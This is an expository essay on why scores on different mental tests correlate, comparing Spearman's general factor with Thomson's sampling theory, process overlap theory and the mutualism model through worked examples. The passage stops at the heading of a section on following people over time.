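# Sampling, process overlap and mutualism: explaining the positive manifold without a single general ability

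## Why test scores correlate, and the case for a single general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as defining words and copying a pattern in coloured blocks. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. They have replicated it for more than a century without agreeing on its cause. The usual explanation is a general ability, a single real capacity that every test draws on and that some people have more of than others. Rival theories instead attribute the correlations to tests drawing on overlapping sets of small components (sampling theories) or to separate abilities helping one another grow (the mutualism model).

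The single-ability view began with the English psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared the ranks of boys at a preparatory school in several subjects with their skill at telling two nearly identical tones apart. Classics correlated at 0.83 with French and 0.70 with mathematics. Pitch discrimination, which was not a school subject, correlated at 0.66 with Classics and 0.45 with mathematics. He was most struck that, whichever subject he started from, its correlations with the others fell in nearly the same order, with Classics at the top and mathematics near the bottom. He concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because all of them share in "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in parentheses were a substantial concession, since a group of functions is not one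 ability, but the singular reading prevailed.

### Factor analysis on four tests

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. If two tests correlate at 0.72, people who score one standard deviation above the average on the first will score, on average, 0.72 standard deviations above it on the second. Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, is a method for finding a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would reproduce a table of such correlations. The correlation between a test and a factor is the test's loading, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for.

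Suppose four invented tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one factor. A person's standardised score on each test is the test's loading times the person's position on the factor, plus a remainder specific to that test. If the remainders are unrelated, any two tests share only the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

| | Loading | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory |
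|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.7 | | | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.6 | | | |

A researcher has only the six correlations and must work backwards to the loadings. Multiplying reasoning's correlations with vocabulary and arithmetic, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, the square of reasoning's loading of 0.9. The other loadings can be found the same way. The four squared loadings are 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, and their mean is 0.575, so the factor accounts for 57.5% of the variance in this small battery. It is a general factor because every test in the battery loads positively on it. The general factor in human test scores is usually written g.

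One can always draw up a list of loadings, so Spearman needed a check that the data could fail. His later work supplied one, the tetrad difference. It takes any four tests, pairs them off in two different ways, multiplies the two correlations within each pairing, and subtracts one product from the other. Here, 0.63 × 0.48 − 0.54 × 0.56 = 0. Both products equal 0.3024 because each contains all four loadings exactly once, and the third possible pairing, 0.72 × 0.42, gives the same number. If vocabulary and arithmetic also shared something of their own, such as good schooling, and correlated at 0.66 instead of 0.56, the difference would be about −0.05, and one factor could no longer account for the correlations.

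Spearman's own figures nearly pass this test. For Classics, French, English and mathematics, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, from a sample of a few dozen boys. But he also found an exception, in which two Latin exercises shared something that two French exercises lacked. After he corrected for measurement error, the element common to the Latin pair correlated at 0.86 with the element common to the French pair, whereas a single shared function would have given 1. Psychologists now use the term "group factor" for an extra element that only some tests in a battery share. Modern models place group factors such as memory, speed and verbal skill between the individual tests and g.

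### The evidence for one ability

The general factor is large and appears nearly everywhere. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) reject the idea of a general ability, but in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* they write that the factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, cite the psychologist John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. Carroll found a general component of around 40% or more in every one, including studies by researchers who had reported finding none.

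The same pattern appears outside Western countries. The Psychologist reported that when Warne and Burningham collected datasets from non-Western countries, at least three quarters yielded a single factor on the first analysis. All but one of the others did so on a second round, and the first factor accounted for almost half the variance on average. Positive correlations are very consistent between whole tests but less so between the items inside them. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, notes that published correlation matrices often contain low, zero or even negative values between particular items.

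People rank in almost the same order on the general factors of different broad test batteries, whatever tests the batteries contain, though narrow batteries agree less well with others. *Still just 1 g* (2008) compared the general factors of five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. Many of the tests measured perception and dexterity, and few were verbal. The factors correlated with one another at 0.95 or more, except for that of the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar matrix puzzles. Its lowest correlation with another battery's factor was 0.77. An earlier study of three batteries had found complete agreement. This consistency across batteries is probably the best single piece of evidence for the traditional view, because if the general factor were only a by-product of test selection, it should change when the selection does.

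The general factor also predicts outcomes outside the testing room. Deary and colleagues report that scores at about age 11 correlate at up to 0.8 with national examination results at 16. Scores also correlate moderately with job performance, and somewhat more strongly in complex occupations. An advantage of one standard deviation (15 IQ points) in youth is associated with a 20 to 25% lower risk of illness and death from a range of causes over the following decades. The correlation with mortality is only 0.15 to 0.2, which matters for a population but is of very little use for predicting an individual's risk. The predictive power seems to follow the general factor in particular. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* cites work by the psychologist Arthur Jensen in which the subtests of a standard adult battery predicted school grades roughly in proportion to their loadings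 on g, though the paper's own thesis is that other factors predict educational and occupational outcomes too.

Genetic data show a similar structure. Researchers can estimate how far the same DNA variants are associated with high scores on two different tests, and then factor-analyse those genetic correlations. In one analysis of seven tests, described by Deary and colleagues, a general factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (2025) reports 47% across twelve tests. These results leave open why test scores correlate, because the same genetic factor could appear whether a variant affects one general ability or many separate things in the brain.

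### Candidates for the cause

If a single capacity explains these correlations, researchers should be able to identify it. Spearman proposed a mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of information processing, working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information over a few seconds), brain size, and the efficiency and plasticity of neurons. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) accept that there is ample evidence that such factors play a major role, but note that none has been generally accepted as the single cause. Fifteen years later, Deary and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to g, still described the new associations with genes and brain measures as modest and the mechanistic accounts as lacking.

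Each candidate has problems. People with quick reactions do tend to get higher test scores, but if speed were the general ability, a reaction-time test should be among the purest measures of it. In the genetic analysis of twelve tests, reaction time had the lowest loading, 0.26, compared with 0.92 for verbal and numerical reasoning. A modern proposal revives the idea of mental energy by suggesting that g reflects the working of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Ujma and Kovacs (2020), in *The Mitochondrial Theory of g Is Incompatible with Genetic Evidence*, object that genetic effects on g would then have to act through the mitochondria, which conflicts with genetic findings.

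Working memory is the strongest candidate for a single general ability. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, gave 101 young adults nine tasks of working memory, episodic memory and perceptual speed. The working memory factor loaded 1.00 on the general factor, compared with 0.27 for perceptual speed. But working memory may not be a single ability. Conway and colleagues argue from experiments and correlational studies that it consists of several general attention processes and separate verbal and spatial stores. Equating g with working memory may therefore replace one unexplained composite with another.

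### Cause or summary

The general factor is a statistical dimension that summarises the correlations between test scores, and hardly anyone disputes it. General ability is a hypothesis about why those correlations exist. A good fit between a one-factor model and the data is consistent with a general ability, but it does not rule out other explanations.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, describe two ways to read a factor. On the reflective reading, the factor causes the scores, and each test score is a loading times the factor plus a remainder. On the formative reading, the factor is a weighted sum of the scores. Their example of a formative variable is socioeconomic status, which researchers construct from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it.

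The formative and reflective readings differ on whether improving one ability changes g. Suppose a course of lessons raises a child's vocabulary and nothing else. Under the formative reading, the child's g goes up a little, because one term in the sum has gone up. Under the reflective reading, the child has gained only in what is specific to vocabulary and g is unchanged, since an increase in g would have to raise reasoning, arithmetic and memory as well.

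Most of the case for a general ability looks weaker in this light. Socioeconomic status usefully predicts health, though nobody supposes that it is a single property inside a person. We should therefore expect g to predict exam results and lifespans whether it is a good index or a real cause. *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014) follows the formative reading to its conclusion. If g is only an index, there is no use looking for it in the brain or the genome, and choosing how to weight the tests is a practical matter of which weighting predicts better. However, Borsboom and colleagues point out that psychologists who use the standard factor model have already committed themselves to the reflective reading. These psychologists speak of estimating a person's position on the factor and of the error in that estimate, and there can be no error unless there is a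 true position. That is a fair point about what the model assumes, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

### Differences between people and structure within one

Even a reflective factor need not be a part of anybody's mind. Factor analysis of a test battery works on differences between people, and a score on the factor places one person relative to the others. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, illustrates this with an imaginary John whose g score is 1. In a normal distribution, this means only that 84% of the population score below him. John's score would drop to 0 if he lost some of his ability, but also if everyone else improved by one standard deviation and he stayed the same.

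The philosopher Naftali Weinberger had argued that a variable can be a cause in a population only if it is a cause in at least some of the individuals. Borsboom replied that moving the population counts as a legitimate intervention on John's score, so a causal claim purely about differences is at least coherent. He does not much like this result, because people who search for "genes for intelligence" want to know about something in John, and on this reading their search hardly makes sense.

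The earlier paper by Borsboom and colleagues makes the same point by following Einstein through an item on an intelligence test, the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He sees the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out a few rules, recalls what he knows about addition, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps. People invoke it to explain why Einstein solved more items than John did, but the explanation could involve different steps for different people. The paper cites simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which each simulated person followed a different model, one with a single factor, another with two, and so on. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between these people extremely well.

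Schmiedek and colleagues tested this on real people. Their 101 volunteers, aged 20 to 31, repeated the nine tasks on about 100 days spread over six months. This gave each participant a table of correlations showing whether, on days when they did better than usual at one task, they also did better than usual at the others. The tables differed from one participant to the next, and all of them differed from the table for differences between people. On an index of how evenly the nine tasks reflected a single dimension, with a maximum of 3, differences between people scored 2.93. Variation within people scored 2.08, and only 1.06 once the researchers had removed the gradual effects of practice. After this adjustment, for most tasks, the between-person correlations predicted someone's good and bad days no better than guessing that person's average every time.

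The result shows that the structure of one person's mind can't be inferred from differences between people. It is much weaker evidence against a general ability. If that ability depends on genes and the lasting structure of the brain, it will barely change from day to day, so daily ups and downs would not reveal it even if it existed.

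## Sampling theories: Thomson's bonds and process overlap theory

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that the orderly pattern Spearman had found in the correlations between tests can arise without a general ability, which Spearman had thought necessary. In Thomson's sampling theory, tests share small components, but no single component has to be involved in every test. Process overlap theory, the best-known modern theory derived from it, replaces these unspecified components with named mental processes.

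### Thomson's dice

Spearman had considered whether group factors alone could produce the pattern. He reasoned that tests sharing a group factor would correlate highly with one another and hardly at all with the rest, so the table would show separate clumps of high correlations instead of a smooth gradient. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, pointed out that this holds only if the group factors do not overlap. If one factor affects tests A, B and C and another affects C, D and E, test C belongs to both groups and the clumps begin to merge.

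Thomson used dice to keep psychological controversy out of the argument. Each test was a set of dice, and a boy's mark was the total they showed. Two tests that share dice will correlate, and the correlation equals the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two set sizes. Two of his tests had 20 and 21 dice and shared 5, which gives a correlation of 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24.

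Thomson spread ten tests over 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards several, though none towards more than five. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and analysed the test totals as if they were marks. Spearman's criterion at the time was a corrected correlation between the columns of the correlation table, which should be 1 if a general factor is present. For the dice, it averaged 1.04 (the correction can push it above 1), and 1.01 on a stricter version.

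Thomson also calculated the correlations his arrangement would give in the long run and compared them with those from an arrangement in which 19 dice counted towards every test. The two sets differed by 0.016 on average. He estimated that a researcher would need more than 1,000 people to tell them apart.

In his reply, Spearman compared the experiment to prearranged cards and coins. Thomson agreed that he had chosen which dice went with which tests, but argued that Spearman's criterion could not detect the difference. He warned readers not to conclude "hastily and illogically" that general ability was a fiction.

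### Bonds drawn at random

In Thomson's later version, chance determined which components each test drew on. He called the components bonds and declined to say exactly what they were, though he wrote that test performance depends on inherited genes, pieces of information, practised skills and habits of thought. Suppose there are N equally important bonds, which vary independently from person to person. Each test draws on any given bond with a fixed probability p, which Thomson called the test's richness.

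Tredoux (2025), a critic of the theory, sets out the derivation. Test i uses about pᵢN bonds and test j about pⱼN. Since the draws are independent, the tests have about pᵢpⱼN bonds in common. The rule for dice then gives the correlation:

pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and the four invented tests from the previous section have p values of 0.81 for reasoning, 0.64 for vocabulary, 0.49 for arithmetic and 0.36 for memory. Reasoning then uses about 810 bonds and vocabulary about 640. They share about 518, so their correlation is 518 / √(810 × 640) = 0.72. The other five correlations also match the earlier table exactly. A test's loading is therefore √p, and p is the share of its variance that the general factor accounts for. The tetrad differences are zero for any values of p.

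The general factor in this model is a person's total across the whole pool of bonds. A test that uses pN of the N bonds correlates with that total at pN / √(pN × N), which is again √p. In Thomson's words, "the tests are part of g, not g part of the tests". Different broad batteries sample the same pool, so their general factors estimate the same total. This explains why those factors agree so closely, which was described in the previous section as the best evidence for a single ability.

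Yet very few bonds are general. Only about 9% of the bonds in the example would serve all four tests (0.81 × 0.64 × 0.49 × 0.36). With ten tests that each used half the pool, about one bond in a thousand would serve all ten.

Most psychologists came to prefer Spearman's view, but *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) updated and revived Thomson's. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) then showed how to fit the updated model to real scores and estimate each person's mental capacity. It found Thomson's and Spearman's models "statistically indistinguishable", although the two imply very different things about the brain.

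*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of notes, suggests looking beyond correlations to distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's. With four tests and one factor, people's expected scores must lie along a line in four-dimensional space, whereas with more bonds than tests they could lie anywhere. This would separate the models only if whatever is specific to each test is noise, because stable skills specific to vocabulary or arithmetic would move expected scores off the line under Spearman's model too.

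### Objections to the bonds

The psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen, who both defended general ability, thought Thomson's theory fitted the evidence badly. One difficulty is that narrow tests can have high loadings on g. A matrix test contains only one kind of puzzle, yet it is among the better measures of g. On Thomson's model, it must therefore draw on a large share of the pool of bonds. That is possible, since a test can be narrow in content and still require many components, but nobody can count bonds, and the only evidence that a matrix test uses so many is the high loading they were meant to explain. Tredoux notes that Jensen considered the theory too vague to falsify directly, which seems fair on this point.

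A much weaker objection is that tests with little in common, such as vocabulary and block patterns, can correlate strongly. When tests draw bonds at random, any two that each use most of the pool must overlap, however different they look. The model is less able to explain the correlations between tests that look alike. Two verbal tests correlate more than their loadings on g predict, which is why psychologists need group factors, and a pool without structure cannot produce them.

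Brain damage poses a similar problem. It can destroy one ability and leave others almost intact, but an injury that removed a tenth of the bonds at random would take about a tenth of every test's bonds. By 1939 Thomson was writing that education and life organise the mind into "pools" or "clusters". This would account for both group factors and the selective effects of brain damage, but it means the theory no longer relies on chance alone.

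Eysenck also doubted the theory because of data on reaction times and other very simple tasks. But the theory can easily accommodate weak correlations with such tasks, since a task with a loading of 0.26 would need only about 7% of the bonds.

Tredoux argues that Thomson assumed what he was supposed to explain. Because any bond can in principle help with any test, Tredoux reasons, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the pool is general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces". The psychologist Cyril Burt made much the same argument in 1940, writing that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel even if someone insists that it consists of innumerable grains. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (Deary, Cox and Ritchie, 2016) quotes Burt's passage with approval.

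Thomson called this objection a misunderstanding. In 1949 he replied that his theory implied that the causes behind all the factors were "an inextricable tangle", not merely that g was composite.

This answer is too vague, but there is a better one. Tredoux is right that sharing bonds produces positive correlations only if a bond that helps with one test doesn't hinder another, and Thomson simply assumed this. That doesn't imply that each bond is a piece of general ability, because once we fix which bonds each test uses, most bonds serve some tests and not others. Strengthening one bond would raise scores only on the tests that use it, whereas strengthening a general ability would raise scores on all of them. Burt's bushel describes the correlations well, and these are the same in both models, but the models differ in what they predict would happen if someone changed one of the causes.

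### Process overlap theory

This disagreement is hard to test while nobody knows what a bond is. In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, in which tests sample identifiable kinds of mental processes. Executive processes control attention. They keep a goal in mind, suppress distractions, switch between tasks or update the contents of memory. Other processes are specific to a domain, such as verbal or spatial material. Conway and colleagues trace the emphasis on executive processes to research on working memory, which correlates strongly with intelligence. They attribute this correlation to the control of attention.

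In process overlap theory, no single process is necessary for every item on every test. But tests in all domains need executive processes, so scores correlate across domains. Verbal processes further raise the correlations among verbal tests only. The theory can therefore explain group factors, which Thomson's unstructured pool of bonds could not. Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, depends most on executive processes, so it correlates most strongly with g.

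Kovacs and Conway also changed how the components combine. Thomson's bonds simply add up. In process overlap theory, strengths add up within a domain, but an item requires a person to succeed separately in each domain it involves. For a given person and item, the formula is:

P(correct) = ∏ₗ 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₘ aₗ(θₗₘ − bₗ)))

Here θₗₘ is the person's level on process m in domain l, bₗ is the item's difficulty in that domain, and aₗ sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The model sums over the processes that the item uses within each domain, so a strong spatial process can make up for a weak one. It then multiplies across domains, so strong spatial processes cannot make up for weak executive ones.

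Suppose someone has a 0.5 chance of meeting an item's executive demands and a 0.9 chance of meeting its spatial demands. The chance of a correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 0.5, while raising the executive chance to 0.9 would raise it to 0.81. Process overlap theory therefore describes executive processes as a bottleneck.

The bottleneck would also explain a pattern that Spearman proposed in 1927, in which tests correlate less strongly among people of higher ability. A person might have a 0.8 chance of meeting the verbal demands of one item and a 0.8 chance of meeting the spatial demands of another. If better executive ability raises their chance of meeting each item's executive demands from 0.3 to 0.6, their chance of success on each item doubles from 0.24 to 0.48. For someone whose executive chance starts at 0.95, the same improvement in underlying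 ability raises it only to about 0.985, and the chance of success on each item rises from 0.76 to 0.79. Among people with high executive ability, differences in that ability therefore hardly affect scores, and specific skills matter more.

There may not be much of a pattern to explain. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* judges the effect to be weak and describes a meta-analysis that supported it overall, although only a little more than half of the studies included directly confirmed it. Deary and colleagues tested a related prediction in 681 people aged about 73, using the size of the frontal lobes, which support many executive processes. The general factor accounted for 52.7% of the variance in those with the most shrinkage and 29.1% in those with the least. The difference was in the direction the theory predicts but was not statistically significant.

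### A simulated general factor

Conway and colleagues tested whether these ingredients would produce g. They gave each of 1,000 simulated people 200 unrelated processes: 50 executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 for fluid reasoning. The simulated people then took nine tests of 100 items, three in each non-executive domain. On average, a verbal or spatial item used 6 executive processes and 14 from its own domain, while a fluid reasoning item used 14 executive processes and 6 from its own domain.

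Across 200 runs, a standard model with g above three group factors fitted the scores almost perfectly. Its average RMSEA, a measure of misfit that researchers usually want below 0.08, was 0.01. Fluid reasoning had the highest loading on g, as it does in real data. Kan, van der Maas and Kievit (*Process Overlap Theory*, 2016) had already obtained a strong general factor from scores simulated on the theory's assumptions, and Hao reports another such result in *Simulating the Process Overlap Theory of Intelligence*.

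These simulations show that a good fit for a model with g at the top does not prove that there is a single underlying process. It is more debatable whether Conway's simulated people lacked a general ability. Each executive process was used in about 12 of the 100 items in a verbal test and 28 of those in a fluid reasoning test. The chance that a verbal test never used a given executive process was about three in a million. So although no process was necessary for every item, in effect every test used all the executive processes, and used them about equally. A person's total across the executive processes therefore influenced all nine tests, much as a general ability would.

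### Tests on real people

Process overlap theory predicts that if the executive processes are independent, each should account for its own part of the variance in g. A theory with a single executive ability would not predict this. In the simulation, separate tests of inhibition (suppressing automatic responses), updating (refreshing memory) and shifting (switching tasks) each accounted for about 16% of the variance in g.

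Conway and colleagues found a different pattern in real data when they reanalysed three datasets of 243, 234 and 945 people, with some overlap between the last two. Updating predicted g, with standardised effects of 0.53, 0.68 and 0.68, but inhibition and shifting had no significant effect in any dataset. Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, studied selective attention, sustained attention and speed of decision in 228 people. These measures largely explained the same part of the correlations between tests.

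Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, isolated executive processes in 237 young adults by comparing demanding and easy versions of the same tasks. The resulting factors for inhibition, shifting and removing items from memory correlated with fluid intelligence at between 0.02 and −0.22. General slowness correlated with it more strongly, at between −0.17 and −0.36.

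Conway and colleagues blame the tasks, since none measures only one process. Executive tasks are indeed hard to use, and many rely on the difference between a person's reaction times in two conditions, which can be unreliable. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2022), in *Attention control and process overlap theory*, show that if each condition has a reliability of 0.9 and the two correlate at 0.8, the difference has a reliability of only 0.5. But Frischkorn and von Bastian used a statistical model that removes measurement error, so unreliability cannot fully explain their weak correlations. And if every failure can be attributed to impure tasks, none of these studies could refute the theory.

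Burgoyne and colleagues avoided difference scores and got a much stronger result, though it fits poorly with a theory of many independent processes. They analysed data from 399 adults aged 18 to 35 on attention control, working memory, fluid intelligence and the ability to distinguish sounds. A single attention control factor loaded 0.98 on g, compared with 0.72 to 0.81 for the other three abilities.

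They then replaced g with attention control to see what correlations remained. The correlation between fluid intelligence and sound discrimination fell from 0.58 to a non-significant −0.13, and that between working memory and fluid intelligence fell from 0.70 to 0.37. The correlation between working memory and sound discrimination reversed from 0.38 to −0.48, which they could not explain. They also had no tests of vocabulary or other knowledge, which probably depend less on attention, so a loading of 0.98 may not hold in a broader battery.

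### Does the bottleneck bring general ability back?

Burgoyne and colleagues argue, in effect, that if almost every test depends on executive processes, those processes might reasonably be called "general ability". In process overlap theory, executive processes contribute to all sorts of tasks and make performance on them correlate, which is what a reflective general factor is supposed to do. Burgoyne and colleagues also find it odd that Kovacs and Conway treat fluid intelligence as a real ability and g as a mere summary, when their diagram derives both from executive processes alone.

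Deary and colleagues tested the supposed difference between g and fluid intelligence. They derived the two factors from separate sets of tests and found that they correlated at 0.98. Both factors also had nearly the same pattern of associations with the size of different frontal and parietal brain regions. Deary and colleagues think the bottleneck resembles a 1992 theory by the psychologist Mike Anderson. They compare his theory to a cassette player, where a poor player spoils every tape and each tape also has its own faults.

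Conway and colleagues reply that there are many executive processes, and that psychologists have already distinguished at least nine, including goal maintenance, updating and task switching. But they concede that if all these processes were interchangeable, one could reasonably treat them together as a single general ability. In their own simulation, the processes are very nearly interchangeable, because each test draws on all of them with the same probability.

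Whether executive processes act as a general ability therefore depends on whether different tests need them in different proportions, not on how many processes there are. Many parts can produce a single capacity, as an engine's parts produce one power output that limits the car on every road. Deary and colleagues suggest something similar for g, with many separate biological influences combining into one psychological capacity. If a verbal test relied more on goal maintenance and a spatial test more on updating, no single executive score could represent all the processes. If every test needed much the same mixture, the total would behave like a general ability, and "executive bottleneck" would be a more informative name for it.

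Accounts of the theory differ on how the executive processes combine. Conway and colleagues let one executive process make up for another, whereas Frischkorn and von Bastian describe a version in which each can block success by itself. Only the compensating version reduces a person's executive processes to a single total on each item. On present evidence, the executive processes look less independent than the theory requires, but better tasks could change that conclusion.

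### IQ as an index

Kovacs and Conway take a formative view of g. They regard specific abilities as real causes of test scores, but g and IQ as weighted summaries of those abilities. Thomson had similarly written that factors might be no more real than a cost-of-living index.

If an IQ score is an index of separate abilities, a good IQ test needs a wide range of tasks to cover them. A profile of those abilities will often give a psychologist more information than the total score, especially when someone's scores are uneven. Researchers looking for causes in genes or the brain would do better to study the specific abilities.

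Testing broadly and reporting a profile makes sense even if g turns out to be a real capacity, because group factors exist either way. Advising geneticists and neuroscientists to study only specific abilities is riskier. If executive processes do work as a unit, these researchers would miss the cause that most of the tests share.

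## Mutualism: abilities that help one another grow

In Thomson's theory and process overlap theory, two tests correlate because taking them uses some of the same components. The mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, places the cause in childhood, when abilities that start out unrelated help one another grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. By adulthood the abilities correlate, so tests of them correlate too, even if each test measures only one ability.

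### From lakes to minds

The model borrows from ecology. Suppose biologists measure the water quality of several small lakes and the number and variety of their plants and animals. If the lakes that do well on one measure also do well on the rest, factor analysis will produce a general factor of lake quality. The effects of the species and the water on one another could produce this factor without a single underlying cause comparable to mental energy. Van der Maas and colleagues admit that the comparison is simplified, since real lakes also contain a lot of competition.

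Their equation is adapted from one that biologists use for interacting populations. For each ability i:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing. The growth rate aᵢ sets how steeply the ability rises. Kᵢ is the ability's resource, the level it would reach without help from the others, and might depend on the size or speed of the relevant brain systems. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from ability j to ability i. The sum runs over all the other abilities.

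The first term gives an S-shaped curve in which growth is rapid at first and stops when the ability reaches the limit set by its resource. The second term adds growth in proportion to the levels of the other abilities. People differ in their starting levels, growth rates and resources, but the links between abilities are the same for everyone.

Growth stops when dxᵢ/dt is zero. Dividing the equation by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ then gives:

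xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability settles at its resource plus the help it receives. For all the abilities together, this is x = K + Mx, or:

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

Here x and K are lists of the abilities and resources, M is the table of links, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse equals I + M + M² + …, so it includes direct help, help passed on through one other ability, and so on. Starting levels and growth rates don't appear because they affect how a child develops but not the child's final ability levels.

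### Sixteen abilities

The paper's main case has 16 abilities, and every link is 0.05. The resources are uncorrelated, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For someone whose resources are all 3, every ability settles at the same level x, where x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x = 3 + 0.75x. This gives x = 12, four times what each ability would reach alone.

If one resource rises by 1, its own ability eventually gains d and each of the other 15 abilities gains e. Each of those 15 gets help from the first ability and from the other 14, so e = 0.05d + 14 × 0.05e, which makes e one-sixth of d. The first ability gets help from all 15, so d = 1 + 15 × 0.05e. The solution is d = 1.14 and e = 0.19.

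An ability therefore depends six times as strongly on its own resource as on any other. In units of 0.19, its variance is proportional to 6² + 15 × 1² = 51. The covariance of any two abilities is proportional to 6 + 6 + 14 = 26, with 6 from each of their own resources and 1 from each of the other 14. Their correlation is 26/51, or 0.51. A general factor would account for 51% of the variance, in the middle of the range found in real test batteries, even though 71% of the variance in each ability (36/51) comes from its own resource.

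Van der Maas and colleagues compared this case with two others, simulating 1,000 people in each.

| Scenario | Resources | Links | Typical correlation between abilities | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | Uncorrelated | 0 | About 0 | None |
| Correlated resources | Correlated at 0.5 | 0 | About 0.5 | One |
| Mutualism | Uncorrelated | 0.05 | About 0.5 | One |

In the scenario with correlated resources, as in the traditional explanation, a common cause raises or lowers all of a person's resources together. A researcher with only the test scores could not distinguish this scenario from mutualism.

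### Different routes to the same total

In the mutualism scenario, adding 1 to any resource adds 4 to the total of the 16 abilities. One person might be 1 above average on each of two memory resources, another might be 1 above average on each of two language resources, and a third might be 0.125 above average on all 16 resources. All three would have a total of 200, compared with the average of 192. They may have nothing in common except that total, whereas if g were a single capacity, people with the same level of g would have the same amount of that capacity.

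The sum of the resources affects every test, so a critic could call it a general ability. The same objection has some force against process overlap theory. It is weaker against mutualism because the sum changes only when particular resources change, and each resource benefits its own ability six times as much as any other. An increase in a real general ability with equal loadings would raise all 16 abilities equally.

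The model does not require equal links. To produce group factors, van der Maas and colleagues divided the 16 abilities into four clusters, with links of 0.08 within a cluster and 0.02 between clusters. The steady-state formula gives correlations of about 0.25 within clusters and 0.13 between them. Models with one, two or three factors failed to fit the simulated scores, but a model with four group factors under a general factor fitted well. Even when the links varied so widely that about a fifth were negative, meaning that one ability hindered another's growth, the average correlation between abilities stayed roughly the same.

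In this model, an ability can load highly on the general factor either because it helps the others grow or because they help it. In one simulation, an ability that strongly helped all the others had the highest loading. When van der Maas and colleagues reversed the links, so that the others strongly helped it, it again had the highest loading. The close association between working memory and g therefore does not show whether working memory helps other abilities grow or they help it.

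Mutualism can also explain much of the genetic evidence. A DNA variant that affects only one resource would come to be associated with every ability, producing a genetic general factor. However, tests with higher loadings on g also tend to be more heritable, and the model reproduces this only if genetic influences on different resources are slightly correlated. Van der Maas and colleagues found that correlations below 0.1 were enough, but conceded that assuming any such correlation undermines the idea.

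### How strong can the links be?

If the links are too strong, each improvement sets off larger ones and the abilities grow without limit. The ecologist Robert May called this an "orgy of mutual benefaction". With 16 abilities and equal links, it happens once the links reach 1/15, or about 0.067. Below that, the steady-state formula gives these results:

| Strength of every link | Average final level | Correlation between abilities |
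|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 7.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.51 |
| 0.06 | 30 | 0.87 |
| 0.065 | 120 | 0.99 |

Realistic correlations therefore require link strengths within a narrow range. Van der Maas and colleagues call the strength they used arbitrary and give no reason why human development should produce links close to it. This is a problem for the simple version of the model, though not necessarily for versions with unequal links or some correlation between resources.

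Brain damage raises another difficulty. Van der Maas and colleagues argue that an injury can destroy one ability and spare others because the abilities depended on one another only during development. But the links in their equation are permanent. If one of the 16 abilities fell to zero, the other 15 would gradually fall from 12 to 10, a drop of about three standard deviations. Their explanation works only if the model is changed so that the links fade after childhood.

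Some versions of mutualism imply the same correlations as a factor model. For example, a model with equal links between all abilities implies the same correlations as one factor with equal loadings. In *Extending psychometric network analysis*, Kan, van der Maas and Levine (2019) constructed a table of links that reproduces the correlations implied by a one-factor model of Spearman's school data. The link between Classics and French is 0.28, and that between pitch and music is 0.07. Other versions, such as one with the links arranged in a circle, match no factor model. When the two explanations do match, test scores from a single age cannot distinguish them, however many are collected.

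### Following people over time

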